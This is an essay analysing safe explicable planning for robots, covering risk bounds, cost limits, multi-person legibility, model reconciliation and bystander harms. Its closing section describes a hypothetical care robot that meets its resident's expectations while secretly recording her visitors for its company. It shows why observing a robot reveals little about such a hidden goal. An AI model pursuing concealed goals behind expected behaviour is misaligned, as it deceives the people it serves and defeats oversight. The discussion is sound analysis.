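A robot that knows exactly what a person expects can still cause an accident by doing it, because the person may not know about a hazard. Hanni and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that has to hand someone a box. It can set the box down close to the person or further away. The person expects the near spot, but a cup stands beside it, and the robot might tip the cup over. This hardly matters if the cup is empty, but a spill from a full cup could cause an electric shock, so the robot should choose the far spot when the cup is full. The person hasn't noticed whether the cup is full and expects the near spot in both cases.

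Suppose the cup is full. Setting the box down nearby earns 10 if the cup stays upright, but the robot has a 5% chance of tipping the cup and losing 100. The near spot is worth $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 100 = 4.5$ on average. The far spot is safe and worth 8. The person, who assumes the cup is empty, values the near spot at 10 and the far spot at 8.

A weighted-sum planner adds the two values, with a weight $w$ on the person's. The near spot then scores $4.5 + 10w$ and the far spot $8 + 8w$, so the robot chooses the near spot once $w$ exceeds 1.75. A designer could keep $w$ below 1.75, but this threshold depends on how strongly the person expects the near spot. If the person valued it at 15, the robot would choose it at any weight above 0.5, although the cup would be just as likely to spill. At any positive weight, a strong enough expectation can outweigh the danger.

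### A limit in the robot's own model

Hanni and colleagues call their alternative Safe Explicable Planning. The robot looks for the policy with the highest return in $M_R^H$, but only among policies whose return in $M_R$ is at least a fraction $\delta$ of the best possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\ V^{\pi}_{M_R^H} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}_{M_R}(s) \ge \delta\, V^{*}_{M_R}(s) \ \text{ for every state } s$$

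The designer chooses $\delta$, which is above 0 and at most 1. In the example, the best possible return is 8. With $\delta = 0.9$, a policy must be worth at least 7.2, so the robot uses the far spot however strongly the person expects the near one. With $\delta = 0.5$, the minimum is 4, and the robot chooses the near spot because the person values it more. It is then within its safety bound but still has a one in twenty chance of spilling the water. The method guarantees a limit on how much return the robot gives up to meet expectations, but the designer has to know what limit is safe.

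The limit applies in every state because the robot might start from any of them. It therefore holds throughout the task, so the robot can't use time saved early on for a reckless manoeuvre at the end.

Stating the limit as a fraction can rule out every policy when returns are negative, as they are in any task with only negative rewards. If the robot's best policy has a return of −10, then $\delta = 0.9$ sets the limit at −9, and even the best policy fails. A single state from which the robot can expect only losses is enough to leave it with no acceptable policy. Hanni and colleagues don't discuss this case, and reaching the goal earns a positive reward in all their tests.

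The fraction also changes if the designer adds the same amount to every return. Suppose the robot gets an extra 100 points for delivering the box, whether or not the cup spills. The near spot is then worth 104.5 and the far spot 108, so the near spot reaches 97% of the best return and passes a limit of 0.9, although it is just as dangerous as before. A designer could avoid both problems by limiting the difference from the best return, which is 3.5 with or without the extra points.

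But even a difference would be measured against the best the robot can do. If something blocks the far spot and the robot has to deliver the box, the near spot is its best option and satisfies even the strictest bound, so the method classifies it as safe despite the 5% chance of an electric shock.

To set $\delta$, Hanni and colleagues suggest comparing the robot's best policy with the most cautious sensible one. In one of their test worlds, where a robot walks past a cliff, the path along the edge has a return of 94 and the longest detour has a return of 90, which gives $90/94 = 0.957$. They reason that dangerous policies will have much lower returns than the detour. That is true of a policy likely to send the robot over the edge. However, a fall carries a penalty of 100, so a policy that otherwise earned 94 could have a 2% chance of falling and still pass.

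### Finding policies within the limit

The small version of the cliff world has only 16 squares on which the robot has to make a decision. With four possible moves on each, that already makes $4^{16}$ policies, or about 4.3 billion. Checking them all is impractical, so the program first discards actions that no acceptable policy could contain. For each action in each state, it calculates the return of taking that action once and behaving optimally from then on. It keeps the action only if

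$$Q^{*}_{M_R}(s,a) \ge \delta\, V^{*}_{M_R}(s)$$

An action that fails this test breaches the limit even when everything after it is perfect, so discarding it can't remove an acceptable policy.

The remaining actions may still breach the limit when combined. Suppose the best return is 100, the limit is 90, and two detours each reduce the return by 6. Taking one detour leaves a return of 94, but taking both leaves only 88. In 2015, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib used a stricter test that replaces $\delta$ with $1-(1-\gamma)(1-\delta)$. If $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are both 0.9, this is 0.99, so no action may lose more than 1%. The losses then can't add up to more than 10%, but the test would reject both detours, although the robot could safely take one of them. Hanni and colleagues keep the looser test and check complete policies afterwards.

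There may be no single best policy. One acceptable policy takes the first detour and another takes the second, and the person may find the first policy more natural if the robot starts on the left and the second more natural if it starts on the right. The program therefore looks for the Pareto set, which contains every acceptable policy that no other acceptable policy dominates. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in $M_R^H$ from every state and better from at least one.

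The exact search starts with the robot's optimal policy and changes one action at a time, making only changes that don't raise the policy's return in $M_R$. Once a policy breaches the limit, every policy further down that branch does too, so the search abandons the branch. Hanni and colleagues prove that the search still reaches every policy in the Pareto set.

The method is slow, though. With $\delta = 0.9$, the program took 90 minutes on a laptop to evaluate about 149,000 policies for the small cliff world and find the three in the Pareto set. Discarding actions first reduced the number of policies only slightly, from about 169,000. It helped far more under the strictest bound, $\delta = 1$, where it cut the number from 8,448 to 256.

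A faster, greedy version finds only one policy. It also starts with the robot's optimal policy, but it looks for changes that raise the return in $M_R^H$ and keeps each one only if the limit still holds. On the same grid, it evaluated 19 policies in less than a second. Hanni and colleagues offer a proof that the result always belongs to the Pareto set, but the proof doesn't account for changes that work only as a pair. If one change alone would breach the limit and the other alone would look worse to the person, the program makes neither, even if the two together would satisfy the limit and suit the person better. In that case the result is less explicable than it could be, but it still satisfies the limit.

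For larger problems, the program groups similar states and makes the robot choose the same action throughout each group. A cliff world 100 squares long has 301 states in which the robot must choose an action. Putting them into 10 groups reduces the number of policies from $4^{301}$ to $4^{10}$, or about a million. The guarantees hold only if the same action is right for every state in a group. If one square near the edge is icy and the others in its group are dry, a policy that suits the group could send the robot over the cliff.

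### A cautious observer in the simulations

In both simulated worlds, the person overestimates the danger. The robot's model of the cliff includes no risk of slipping, so its optimal policy follows the edge. The person believes that the robot might slip and that the ground is rougher near the edge, so they expect it to stay as far away as possible. With $\delta = 0.95$, the robot in the long cliff world moved away from the edge but not all the way, because the bound limited how much effort it could waste on avoiding an imaginary danger.

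The second world is a cave on a 5-by-5 grid with a monster called a wumpus, which always moves toward the robot. The robot earns 30 points for each of two gold coins and 100 for leaving the cave, and it loses 100 if the wumpus catches it. The robot's moves always work, but the person thinks they sometimes fail, which would make it risky to go near the wumpus. The robot's optimal policy is to collect both coins, which takes it close to the wumpus. The person expects the robot to keep away and take only one.

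Ignoring discounting and a tiny penalty per step, these policies earn 160 and 130. A bound of 0.9 requires the robot to earn at least 144, so it can't do exactly what the person expects. The exact search found 197 policies in the Pareto set, and the researchers picked the one that stayed furthest from the wumpus on average. Under that policy, the robot took a longer path but still collected both coins.

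Only the test with a real robot included a person who was unaware of a hazard. A two-armed robot called MOVO had to bring a napkin to a person at a table, who expected the robot to put it beside her plate. A vase of water blocked the robot's arm, and in the robot's model, reaching straight past the vase was certain to tip it over. The robot's optimal policy was to leave the napkin beside the vase, further from her.

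With $\delta = 0.85$, the robot drove round to her side of the table and placed the napkin beside the plate. With $\delta = 0.80$, it moved the vase out of the way first. Both plans put the napkin where she expected without making a spill certain.

The second plan still carried some risk. According to the appendix, an attempt to move the vase has a 90% chance of success, a 5% chance of tipping it over and a 5% chance of leaving it where it is. The lower bound was meant to prevent a spill, yet it allowed a plan with about a 5% chance of causing one. This was possible because the designers had set the penalty for a spill at only 10, the same size as the reward for delivering the napkin. With these figures, moving the vase is worth about 9 before discounting. If the penalty had been 100, the plan would have been worth about 4 and would have failed the limit of 8.

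### Why one limit is not enough

In *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, the method's 2025 successor, Hanni and colleagues call explicability and safety "orthogonal issues", meaning that neither ensures the other. A user who doesn't know about a risk may expect the robot to do something dangerous. A user who knows about it but is very averse to it may expect so much caution that the robot gets little done. False fears like those in the simulations have the same effect.

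So a robot can't rely on people's expectations to keep them safe, but those expectations can still be evidence of what is dangerous. People expected the delivery robot described earlier to carry drinks and electronic devices separately, which was also the safer plan. Someone who seems too nervous about a cliff may know that the edge is crumbling. Neither method allows for this, because both assume the robot's model is right about danger.

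The cup example shows how a single bound handles the two kinds of user. In the second row of the table, the cup is empty but the person believes it is full:

| | Near and far spot in $M_R$ | Near and far spot in $M_R^H$ | $\delta = 0.9$ | $\delta = 0.7$ | $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup full, person unaware | 4.5 and 8 | 10 and 8 | Far | Far | Near |
| Cup empty, person fearful | 10 and 8 | 4.5 and 8 | Near | Far | Far |

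With $\delta = 0.9$, the robot overrides both people, and with $\delta = 0.5$ it does what each expects. The middle value works well here because it prevents the spill and still lets the robot humour the fearful person with only a small loss.

This works only because the risk of a spill is fairly large. If it were 2%, the near spot would be worth 7.8 with a full cup, and the designer would need a bound above 0.975 to exclude it. A bound that strict would also stop the robot from humouring the fearful person, because the far spot is worth only 80% of the best return when the cup is empty. No value of $\delta$ would then both exclude the near spot with a full cup and allow the far spot with an empty one.

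Treating low return as danger also lets the robot accept danger to save time. If the near spot saved enough time to be worth 14 when nothing spilled, its average value would be 8.3 even with a 5% risk of a spill. It would then be the robot's optimal choice and would satisfy every bound.

Safe Explicable Policy Search separates the two concerns. The robot has a reward $R$ for its task and one or more cost functions $C_i$ for harm, and the designer sets a limit for each:

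$$\max_{\pi}\ J_{u_H}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_R(\pi) \ge d_0 \ \text{ and } \ J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i$$

Each $J$ is an expected discounted sum. The robot maximises Gong and Zhang's surrogate reward $u_H$, which is high when the observer expects both an action and its result. Suppose the designer requires a task return of at least 5 and at most a 1% chance of a spill. With a full cup, the near spot exceeds the spill limit whether the risk is 5% or 2%, however much time it saves. With an empty cup, both spots meet both requirements, so the robot uses the far spot if the person expects it.

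The two limits also protect against different kinds of bad behaviour. Hanni and colleagues describe a self-driving car that has to join a busy highway. To save energy, it would slow down and wait for a large gap, but its passenger wants to arrive soon and expects it to merge at once. A minimum distance from other cars would prevent a collision, but the car could still accelerate and brake hard to get into small gaps. With a limit on its task return as well, it can't waste that much energy, so it might speed up and slow down gently until a larger gap appears.

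The limits are absolute, so they avoid the problems with fractions of a negative or shifted return. They also don't automatically count the robot's best option as safe. But there may be no policy that satisfies them. If something blocks the far spot and the cup is full, the robot can't deliver the box within the limit on spills. The designer would then have to lower the task requirement, which Hanni and colleagues call challenging. In this example, the sensible choice would be to hold on to the box, but a car already on a slip road can't always stop.

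### Learning within the limits

The first method needs a full description of both models and a limited number of states and actions. Safe Explicable Policy Search handles continuous movement and learns by trial and error. Its policy is a neural network, which it adjusts with a technique called constrained policy optimisation. At each update, the program estimates how a small change $\Delta$ in the network's parameters would affect the surrogate reward, the task reward and the cost. It then solves

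$$\max_{\Delta}\ g^{\top}\Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_R + b_0^{\top}\Delta \ge d_0, \quad J_C + b_1^{\top}\Delta \le d_1, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top} H \Delta \le \varepsilon$$

The vectors $g$, $b_0$ and $b_1$ are the slopes of the three quantities. If the current policy has an expected cost of 2.0 and the limit is 2.5, the program finds the change that makes the robot's behaviour most expected without raising the estimated cost by more than 0.5. $H$ measures how much the policy's behaviour would change, and the last condition keeps each step small because the slopes are reliable only close to the current policy.

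Hanni and colleagues derived a formula for two limits, since the original technique's formula covered only one. They also tried a general-purpose solver, but it didn't produce solutions within a reasonable time. The technique relies on approximate estimates, so a robot may exceed its limits while it learns. If an update makes the policy breach a limit, the program temporarily stops optimising for explicability and takes steps to reduce the breach.

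The surrogate reward changes what counts as explicable in two ways. Safe Explicable Planning rates a policy by how the person imagines it would turn out, with the cup never spilling. The surrogate reward rates what actually happens, so a spill the person thought very improbable lowers the score. Hanni and colleagues also drop the terms that reward randomness. In the earlier example, an observer expects the robot to pass a table on the left 70% of the time. Gong and Zhang wanted the robot to match those proportions, but the new method favours the most expected behaviour, passing on the left every time.

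The first simulation tested whether the limit on harm was necessary. A robot had to reach a goal without entering dangerous areas. The imagined user didn't know about the danger but thought that some nearby boxes were fragile. A robot that pursued only its task pushed a box aside. A robot that followed only the user's expectations and one that used a weighted sum both avoided the boxes but entered the dangerous areas. The robot with both limits avoided the boxes and the dangerous areas.

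The result was predictable, because the other three robots' training objectives didn't account for the dangerous areas. Hanni and colleagues also report that their robot outperformed the others on the task itself. But adding limits can't raise the best possible task reward, so the robot that pursued only the task can't have learned to do it as well as possible. The comparison confirms that a robot needs a limit on harm, but it isn't strong evidence that this method is better than other ways of imposing one.

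In the second simulation, the robot had to reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles called gremlins. The user understood this danger but expected the robot to do extra work by pressing two buttons on the way. All three versions of the robot had a limit on collisions. Without a limit on task performance, the robot pressed both buttons and lost much of its own reward by leaving its route. With that limit, it pressed only the nearer button. A third version, which had no limit on task performance but added the task reward to the surrogate reward, also pressed the nearer button but wandered at random. This comparison is more informative because it separates the effect of the task-performance limit from that of the collision limit.

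Hanni and colleagues then had a robot arm pass cups to a person at a table. The person expected the robot to put a cup close to him, but a glass stood in the way. The robot's own optimal policy left the cup beside the glass, and the policy that followed only his expectations knocked over the glass, which the researchers had replaced with an empty plastic bottle. The robot with both limits gently pushed the glass aside and put the cup near him. A version without the performance limit first picked up the glass and set it down elsewhere, which took longer.

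Pushing a full glass across a table may alarm someone sitting in front of it, even if it saves time. Hanni and colleagues didn't ask anyone whether it would. They also took the surrogate reward as given. If that reward is wrong, the robot will puzzle people, but the limits on harm will still apply.

People may also feel unsafe near a robot that stays within every limit. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) attributes this to changes in trust and social norms, and argues that fixed thresholds are not enough for long-term interaction between people and robots. Even unfounded fear is unpleasant, which is a reason to accommodate a nervous user when the drawbacks are small.

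### Hazards missing from the robot's model

Both methods protect people only from hazards that the robot's model contains. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, states more generally that safety claims require clearly defined hazards. If the robot's model doesn't include the danger of a full cup, the robot values the near spot at 10, as the person does, and no limit will stop it. Harm to other people likewise counts only if the designer includes it in the reward or the costs.

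A robot that is merely unsure may also go wrong. Suppose its camera can't see into the cup and it thinks there is a 50% chance that the cup is full. The near spot is then worth $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 4.5 = 7.25$, just above the limit of 7.2 for $\delta = 0.9$, so the robot puts the box there without checking. A separate 1% limit on the chance of a spill would prevent this, because the chance is 2.5%. But the robot would still go ahead under that limit if it thought the cup had less than a 20% chance of being full.

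The robot could ask whether there is anything in the cup, but neither method includes that option. In the EmbodiSafety benchmark, Cui and colleagues count asking as a possible response. They also specify that a robot should call a person after a failure if damage is continuing, the situation is irreversible, or the robot has no reliable remedy of its own. A planner with formal limits could use a language model's list of risks to find hazards that its designer forgot, but it would still miss those that the model overlooks.

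### Rare disasters

A robot whose model includes every hazard and which always respects its limits may still injure someone, because the limits apply to averages. Suppose a harmless bump scores 1 and a serious injury scores 1,000. A limit of 2.5 per task, the number used in the gremlin simulation, would allow two bumps in every task or one serious injury in every 400 tasks. If 10,000 robots each did one task a day at that injury rate, they would seriously injure an average of 25 people a day.

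Discounting weakens the limit further. With a discount factor of 0.99, an injury after 100 steps counts only 37% as much as an immediate one. Hanni and colleagues acknowledge that their method guarantees safety only in expectation and that single runs may break stricter rules.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) uses a rule based on a near-worst case rather than the average. For each action, the robot predicts the smallest safety margin the action will leave, such as the distance between its arm and the cup. Because this prediction is uncertain, the robot uses a low quantile, $L_\alpha(a)$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the true margin will be smaller than this value in only 1% of cases. The robot may perform the action only if $L_\alpha(a)$ is above zero, and otherwise it must switch to a fallback defined by the designer. A 5% chance of touching the cup would fail this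 test, however much time the near spot saved. But the rule still permits accidents that are rarer than one in a hundred, and it treats a bump the same as an electric shock.

*Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (2023) goes further and requires every possible outcome of an action to be safe. In its example, a robot moves on a 5-by-5 grid with unsafe squares round the outside. A move to the right can end on any of three squares, so the robot may make it only if all three are safe. This rules out even rare disasters, provided that the model includes them as possible outcomes. However, some squares then offer no safe action, and a robot that is already in an unsafe state gets a plan only if it can return to safety in one step. The robot might never move in a kitchen, where almost any movement could conceivably knock something over.

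Guarantees may also depend on when the program stops. Some planners satisfy their safety constraint only after an unlimited number of calculations, but a real robot has to act after a second or two. The planner in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) avoids this problem by deleting any action that turns out to be dangerous in one of its sampled futures. Whenever the program stops, the remaining actions are safe in every future sampled so far, though the samples may still miss a disaster that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

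*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl et al., 2026) proves that its method keeps a robot safe throughout learning. The robot explores but falls back on a cautious policy when its deliberately pessimistic predictions indicate that it should. *SHAPO* (Mani et al., 2026) gives rare unsafe actions more influence on learning, which makes the robot more careful in unfamiliar situations. Either approach could reduce the breaches that Safe Explicable Policy Search has to repair after a bad update.

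Hanni and colleagues suggest shielding, in which a separate program blocks unsafe actions before the robot performs them. This could make the robot harder to understand. A person who expects the near spot will see the arm move toward it and then suddenly turn away, and won't know that the shield has intervened. Because engineers generate shields automatically with formal methods, a shield's decisions are often hard to interpret. A single decision tree covering all of them would be too large to read, so *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* splits the shield's rules into a hierarchy of smaller trees that can show why the shield blocked an action. The useful explanation for the person at the table would be that the cup is full.

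## Several people, conflicting expectations and hidden goals

Limits on harm stop a robot from injuring the person at the table, but the robot must still decide whose expectations to meet when several people are watching. Suppose an operator sends a delivery robot across a hospital lobby where two visitors stand talking. The operator has worked with the robot for months and expects it to take the shortest path, which passes very close to both visitors. The visitors have never seen the robot and expect it to keep well away from them. Each of the three people has a different model of the robot, so there are three versions of $M_R^H$.

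A designer could merge the people's expectations into one model, much as Kulkarni and colleagues built a single model from the majority's answers when their drivers disagreed. Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that a model learned from a crowd is much use with an individual, because people's expectations about tasks vary so widely. In the lobby, a merged model would predict a moderately close pass, which none of the three people expects.

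### A choice among three plans

The robot could instead keep the models separate and score each plan for each person. Suppose 0 means that the plan is exactly what the person expected and 1 means that it surprises them completely:

| Plan | Operator | First visitor | Second visitor | Total | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: straight across the lobby | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Y: round by a back corridor | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
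| Z: slowly, in a curve past the visitors | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

A robot that serves only the operator chooses X, one that minimises the total score chooses Y, and one that minimises the highest score chooses Z.

Each rule has an advantage and a drawback. The operator is responsible for the robot and has to step in when it fails, so it may be more important for the operator to understand it than for passers-by. But a robot that considers only the operator's score would choose X even if it startled fifty visitors. Minimising the total counts everyone equally, but thirty people with trivial surprise scores of 0.05 outweigh one person with a score of 0.9. Minimising the highest score protects whoever is worst off. However, if one visitor found every robot alarming and scored 0.95 for all three plans, the plans would tie and nobody else's scores would matter.

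A designer might try to compromise by multiplying the operator's score by a weight $w$ before adding up the scores. The totals become $1.8$ for X, $0.6w + 0.1$ for Y and $0.3w + 0.8$ for Z. The robot chooses Y if $w$ is below 2.33, Z if it is between 2.33 and 3.33, and X if it is higher. The plan depends on the weight, so the designer still has to decide how much more the operator counts than a visitor.

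A better distance measure would make the scores more accurate, but even with perfect scores, the designer would have to decide how to combine them. That is an ethical decision about what the hospital owes its visitors and how much it may inconvenience them for the sake of faster deliveries. Without that decision, a program can only discard a plan that is worse than some other plan for at least one person and better for nobody, which rules out none of these three. Comparing people's scores also requires a judgement, since 0.4 might mean mild puzzlement for the operator and real fright for a visitor.

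*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), a framework for robots that help without being asked, discusses households whose members want different things. In this framework, the robot learns each user's values and costs and must resolve conflicts between users, for instance by maintaining a hierarchy of control or ownership. A hierarchy makes it clear who decides, and people who share a home may well agree on one. But a hierarchy of users leaves out visitors in a lobby, who neither own nor use the robot.

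### Being clear to a group

People who agree about what a robot can do may still interpret the same movement differently because they stand in different places. *Using Legibility to Improve Interactions with Agents during Multi-User Interactions* (Faria, 2023) describes a café robot that is about to fill John's glass while Mary stands close beside him. The robot's arm moves straight toward John's glass, which also brings it near Mary's. John and Mary each think it is their turn and move their glasses to help, and the glasses collide.

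Faria, Silva and colleagues (2017), in *Me and You Together*, tried a similar task with a real robot that poured water for 33 people in groups of three. Each person had to work out whom the robot was about to serve, then help it or move their cup slightly out of the way. The robot used direct, predictable movements in one round and wide, legible ones in another. In a third round, a hybrid method chose between the two for each cup, using direct movements when other cups surrounded the target and wide ones when they were all on one side. In preliminary tests, wide movements had confused people more than direct ones when the cups were less than 50 cm apart.

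| Movement | Median time to recognise "it's for me" | Median time to recognise "it's for someone else" | Movements that caused confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 2.63 s | 2.66 s | 6 of 33 |
| Legible | 3.00 s | 1.59 s | 1 of 33 |
| Hybrid | 1.70 s | 1.11 s | 0 of 33 |

People recognised the target significantly faster with the hybrid method than with either of the others. The person whose turn it was recognised this no faster with legible movement than with predictable movement. Legible movement may have helped the other two, who recognised about a second sooner that the robot was not coming to them. (The paper gives a p-value of 0.77 for that difference, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.08.) This would make sense, because people can see at once when the robot swings away from their cup. The methods did not differ significantly in the number of confusing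 movements.

The hybrid method follows rules of thumb about where the cups are and doesn't calculate what each person sees. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2021), in *Understanding Robots*, proposed a formula that does:

$$L_{\text{group}}(\xi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L_n(\xi)$$

Here $L_n(\xi)$ is the legibility of the path $\xi$ seen from person $n$'s position, and the group's score is the average over all $N$ people. Faria tested the formula in a simulation with three objects on a table and three viewers around it. The program computed 12 paths for the whole group and 36 for single viewers. Some of the paths for single viewers went outside another person's field of view.

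The group path had the higher average legibility in 25 of 36 comparisons. The best group path has, by definition, the highest average of all possible paths, so in the other 11 comparisons the program must have stopped before finding it. Faria suggests that one viewer had an especially good view in those cases, but that can't be the full explanation. A better search should raise the count above 25.

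In an online study, 315 people watched videos of a simulated robot reaching for a soda can, a rubber duck or a telephone. They rated the clearness of paths planned for the whole group at 7.3 on average, compared with 6.5 for paths planned for a single viewer (p = 0.006). Faria and colleagues report that people also recognised the target sooner and more confidently with the group paths. The researchers pooled the results for all the single-viewer paths, so the comparison shows an average gain but not whether the group paths were worse for the viewer with the best view.

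Averaging legibility raises the same ethical question as adding up surprise. A path that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 for three people has a higher average than one that scores 0.65 for each, but it leaves the third person mostly guessing. Faria weighted everyone equally so as not to favour anyone, which is reasonable when the robot doesn't know whose view is best, but equal weights don't guarantee that everyone can tell equally well what the robot is doing.

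*Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) extended the idea to teams of software agents. In one simulation, two agents had to pick up six items on a grid, and neither could lift an item alone. The leader knew the order, and the follower had to infer it from the leader's movements. Teams with a legible leader performed as well as or better than teams whose leader took the most efficient route. A detour by one agent can therefore be worthwhile if it keeps a partner from going to the wrong place. But the follower was a program that inferred goals with Bayes' rule, so the result may not hold for human partners.

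### One explanation for several listeners

When people disagree only because they have different information, the robot can correct them through model reconciliation. The method originally dealt with one observer whose beliefs the robot knew. *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) extended it to several people at once.

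Their example is a robot in a damaged building that needs tools from a colleague on site before it can survey a room. The commander outside expects the robot to go all the way to the colleague. The colleague expects to meet it part of the way, and also expects it to take a long detour afterwards, because he wrongly believes a corridor is blocked. The robot's best plan is to meet him at a third place, on its way to the room. Both people would see this plan as optimal if they knew three things: one passage is blocked, another is open, and the corridor is open. Neither knows the first two, but the commander already knows the third.

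If the robot works out a separate explanation for each person, the explanations may be inconsistent, and teammates who compare them may become confused and lose trust in the robot.

To find one explanation for everybody, the program builds two artificial models out of people's actual ones. The permissive model includes every open passage and useful ability that anyone believes in, and leaves out any obstacle that only some people believe in. The restrictive model does the opposite. The program then looks for the smallest set of corrections after which two things are true:

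1. The plan works in the restrictive model. It then works in everyone's model.
2. The plan is the cheapest one in the permissive model. The robot has the most alternatives there, so nobody's model can contain a cheaper plan.

The program therefore has to check only two models, however many people there are. This saved no time with two possible models, but with 16 the program took 292 seconds, compared with 936 when explaining the plan for each model separately.

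The drawback is that people hear things they already know. In 15 test problems with one listener whose beliefs were uncertain, the explanations contained an average of 3.7 corrections, 1.7 of which may have been unnecessary. The robot can shorten an explanation by asking first, for example, whether the commander knows that a path has collapsed. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that this lets the robot exploit gaps in a person's knowledge, which might count as lying by omission. They demonstrated the method on a robot but did not test whether groups of people found the explanations convincing.

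Even a perfect explanation resolves only disagreements about facts. The visitors in the lobby could learn exactly how the robot steers and brakes and still object to how close it passes.

### When a bystander bears the cost

Someone who orders lunch by delivery robot expects it to take the shortest route. On a narrow pavement, the robot may force a person with a pram to step into the road. The customer's model of the robot includes the route and the lunch but not the person with the pram. Because the planner uses only the customer's expectations, the plan is perfectly explicable by its measure.

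The robot could treat pedestrians as observers too, which would help while its behaviour still surprises them. But if the robot never gives way, people on that street will come to expect it. They will still be stepping into the road, but their surprise scores will fall to zero, which a planner that minimises surprise would score as an improvement.

It is better to count the harm directly. Safe Explicable Policy Search, which sets separate limits on task performance and harm, could count each pedestrian the robot forces off the pavement as harm. The limit on harm would then apply whatever the customer or the pedestrians expected. But it would cover only the harms that designers had thought of, and they would have to find out from bystanders what those are.

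Field studies suggest this is difficult. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, put a robot that looked like an ordinary delivery robot in three public places over nine days. A researcher steered it by remote control and made it get stuck in front of obstacles it supposedly couldn't identify. Two binocular-like lenses then flipped open on top. Passers-by who bent down to look through them saw a picture of the obstacle and a request for help, and could answer aloud.

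In the first few days, most people walked past without paying much attention. The researchers added a flagpole that waved and pointed, which made little difference, and later added a two-note beep. They had avoided spoken requests because people in earlier laboratory work had found them impolite. Yu and colleagues stress that bystanders, unlike a robot's users, have no obligation to deal with it. This also limits what a robot can learn from them. Someone who walks past may accept the robot, dislike it or not have noticed it, so a program that treated silence as approval would be wrong in the last two cases.

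Bystanders who do react may be too generous in interpreting a robot's behaviour. *Playing the Robot's Advocate* (Rudaz and Licoppe, 2025) analysed recordings made in 2022 of visitors talking to Pepper, a humanoid robot, at a science museum in Paris. In one, a man asked Pepper for a joke and got no answer. Two women behind him said the robot hadn't finished its dance and he was disturbing it. Pepper told him to say "stop dancing", and when he did, it replied that it couldn't, because it wasn't dancing. One of the women said it was trolling him. In another recording, a girl laughed and Pepper said "pardon?", which its program produces when it detects sound but can't make out any words. The adults with her took this to mean that she should have introduced herself, so she then did.

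These bystanders treated malfunctions as sensible behaviour. If someone had asked them to label each of the robot's actions, as Zhang and colleagues did with participants in their block-tower study, they could have labelled nearly all of them, and the robot would have received a high explicability score for jokes and manners that were not in its program. Rudaz and Licoppe selected episodes in which this happened, so they don't show how common it is, and museum visitors are probably more playful than commuters. But the episodes do show that a robot can seem competent partly because the people around it work to make sense of what it does.

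Bystanders sometimes do physical work for robots. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in transit spaces, cites research from Tallinn in which passers-by freed delivery robots stuck in snow. Many of the helpers may have enjoyed it, but Yu and colleagues also cite concerns that bystanders who help commercial robots are doing "invisible labour" for the companies that own them. A planner that relies on such help should count it against a plan, even though people give it willingly and may come to expect the robot to need it.

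Researchers are rarely nearby to notice any of this with ordinary street robots. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a study of delivery robots on crowded streets, notes that commercial robots increasingly operate in public spaces outside researchers' control. The companies that run them will hear from customers whose deliveries are late, but a pedestrian who had to step aside may not know whom to complain to.

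### When the expectation itself is unacceptable

A shop owner expects his security robot to follow teenagers from a particular ethnic minority around the shop, because the previous guard did. He knows all the relevant facts about the robot and the shop. The most explicable plan is to follow the teenagers, and a robot that treats all customers alike will puzzle him.

Collecting expectations from more people won't necessarily help. Gong and Zhang ask people which of two behaviours is more expected. This helps to keep preferences out of the answers, but it also excludes disapproval. A person who thinks the practice is disgraceful could truthfully answer that guards usually do it, which would raise the surrogate reward.

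The planner therefore has to apply the norm before it considers expectations. It can remove every plan that singles people out by ethnicity, just as it would remove plans that break a safety bound, and then choose the most explicable of the rest. The norm has to be a strict limit here. If it were a penalty weighed against surprise, the expectations of a sufficiently prejudiced owner could outweigh it.

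The robot can still make its behaviour understandable to the owner by telling him that it doesn't select people by ethnicity. His model of the robot then includes this rule, so he will expect the robot to follow it. The explanation succeeds if he can predict what the robot will do, even if he disapproves.

This leaves open who decides which expectations are unacceptable. Discrimination is an easy case because the law often forbids it, but driving a little over the speed limit is harder. Where most drivers do it, a self-driving car that keeps to the limit will surprise and annoy the people behind it, and some of them would say the car is behaving badly. If manufacturers settle such questions privately, they replace the user's judgement with their own. That may be right for a rule that protects other people, but it is harder to justify for a rule that affects only the user, such as a limit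 on how untidy their own kitchen can be.

### Expected behaviour that serves another goal

Suppose a care robot brings a resident tea every afternoon. She expects it to come in, put the cup on the table and leave, and it does exactly that. But the company that runs the robot also wants to know who visits her, and the robot's camera records the room on every trip. Every movement fits the goal she assumes the robot has, and also serves one she doesn't know about.

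Explicability measures how well behaviour fits an assumed goal. To check whether the assumption is right, the resident would have to reason in the opposite direction, from the behaviour to the goal. Bayes' rule shows what she can learn:

$$\frac{P(\text{hidden goal} \mid \text{behaviour})}{P(\text{assumed goal} \mid \text{behaviour})} = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{hidden goal})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{assumed goal})} \times \frac{P(\text{hidden goal})}{P(\text{assumed goal})}$$

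If both goals lead to the same visible behaviour, the first fraction on the right is 1, and watching the robot gives her no evidence about which goal it has. If she thought on the first day that there was a 1% chance of a hidden goal, she should still think so after a year in which the robot made tea faultlessly and had a perfect explicability score every day.

Observing a robot can help reveal a hidden goal if that goal would sometimes change its behavior. Suppose a robot with the hidden goal would behave as expected on nine days out of ten. Thirty days of expected behavior would then multiply the odds of a hidden goal by $0.9^{30}$, or about 0.04, and reduce an initial chance of one in a hundred to about one in 2,300.

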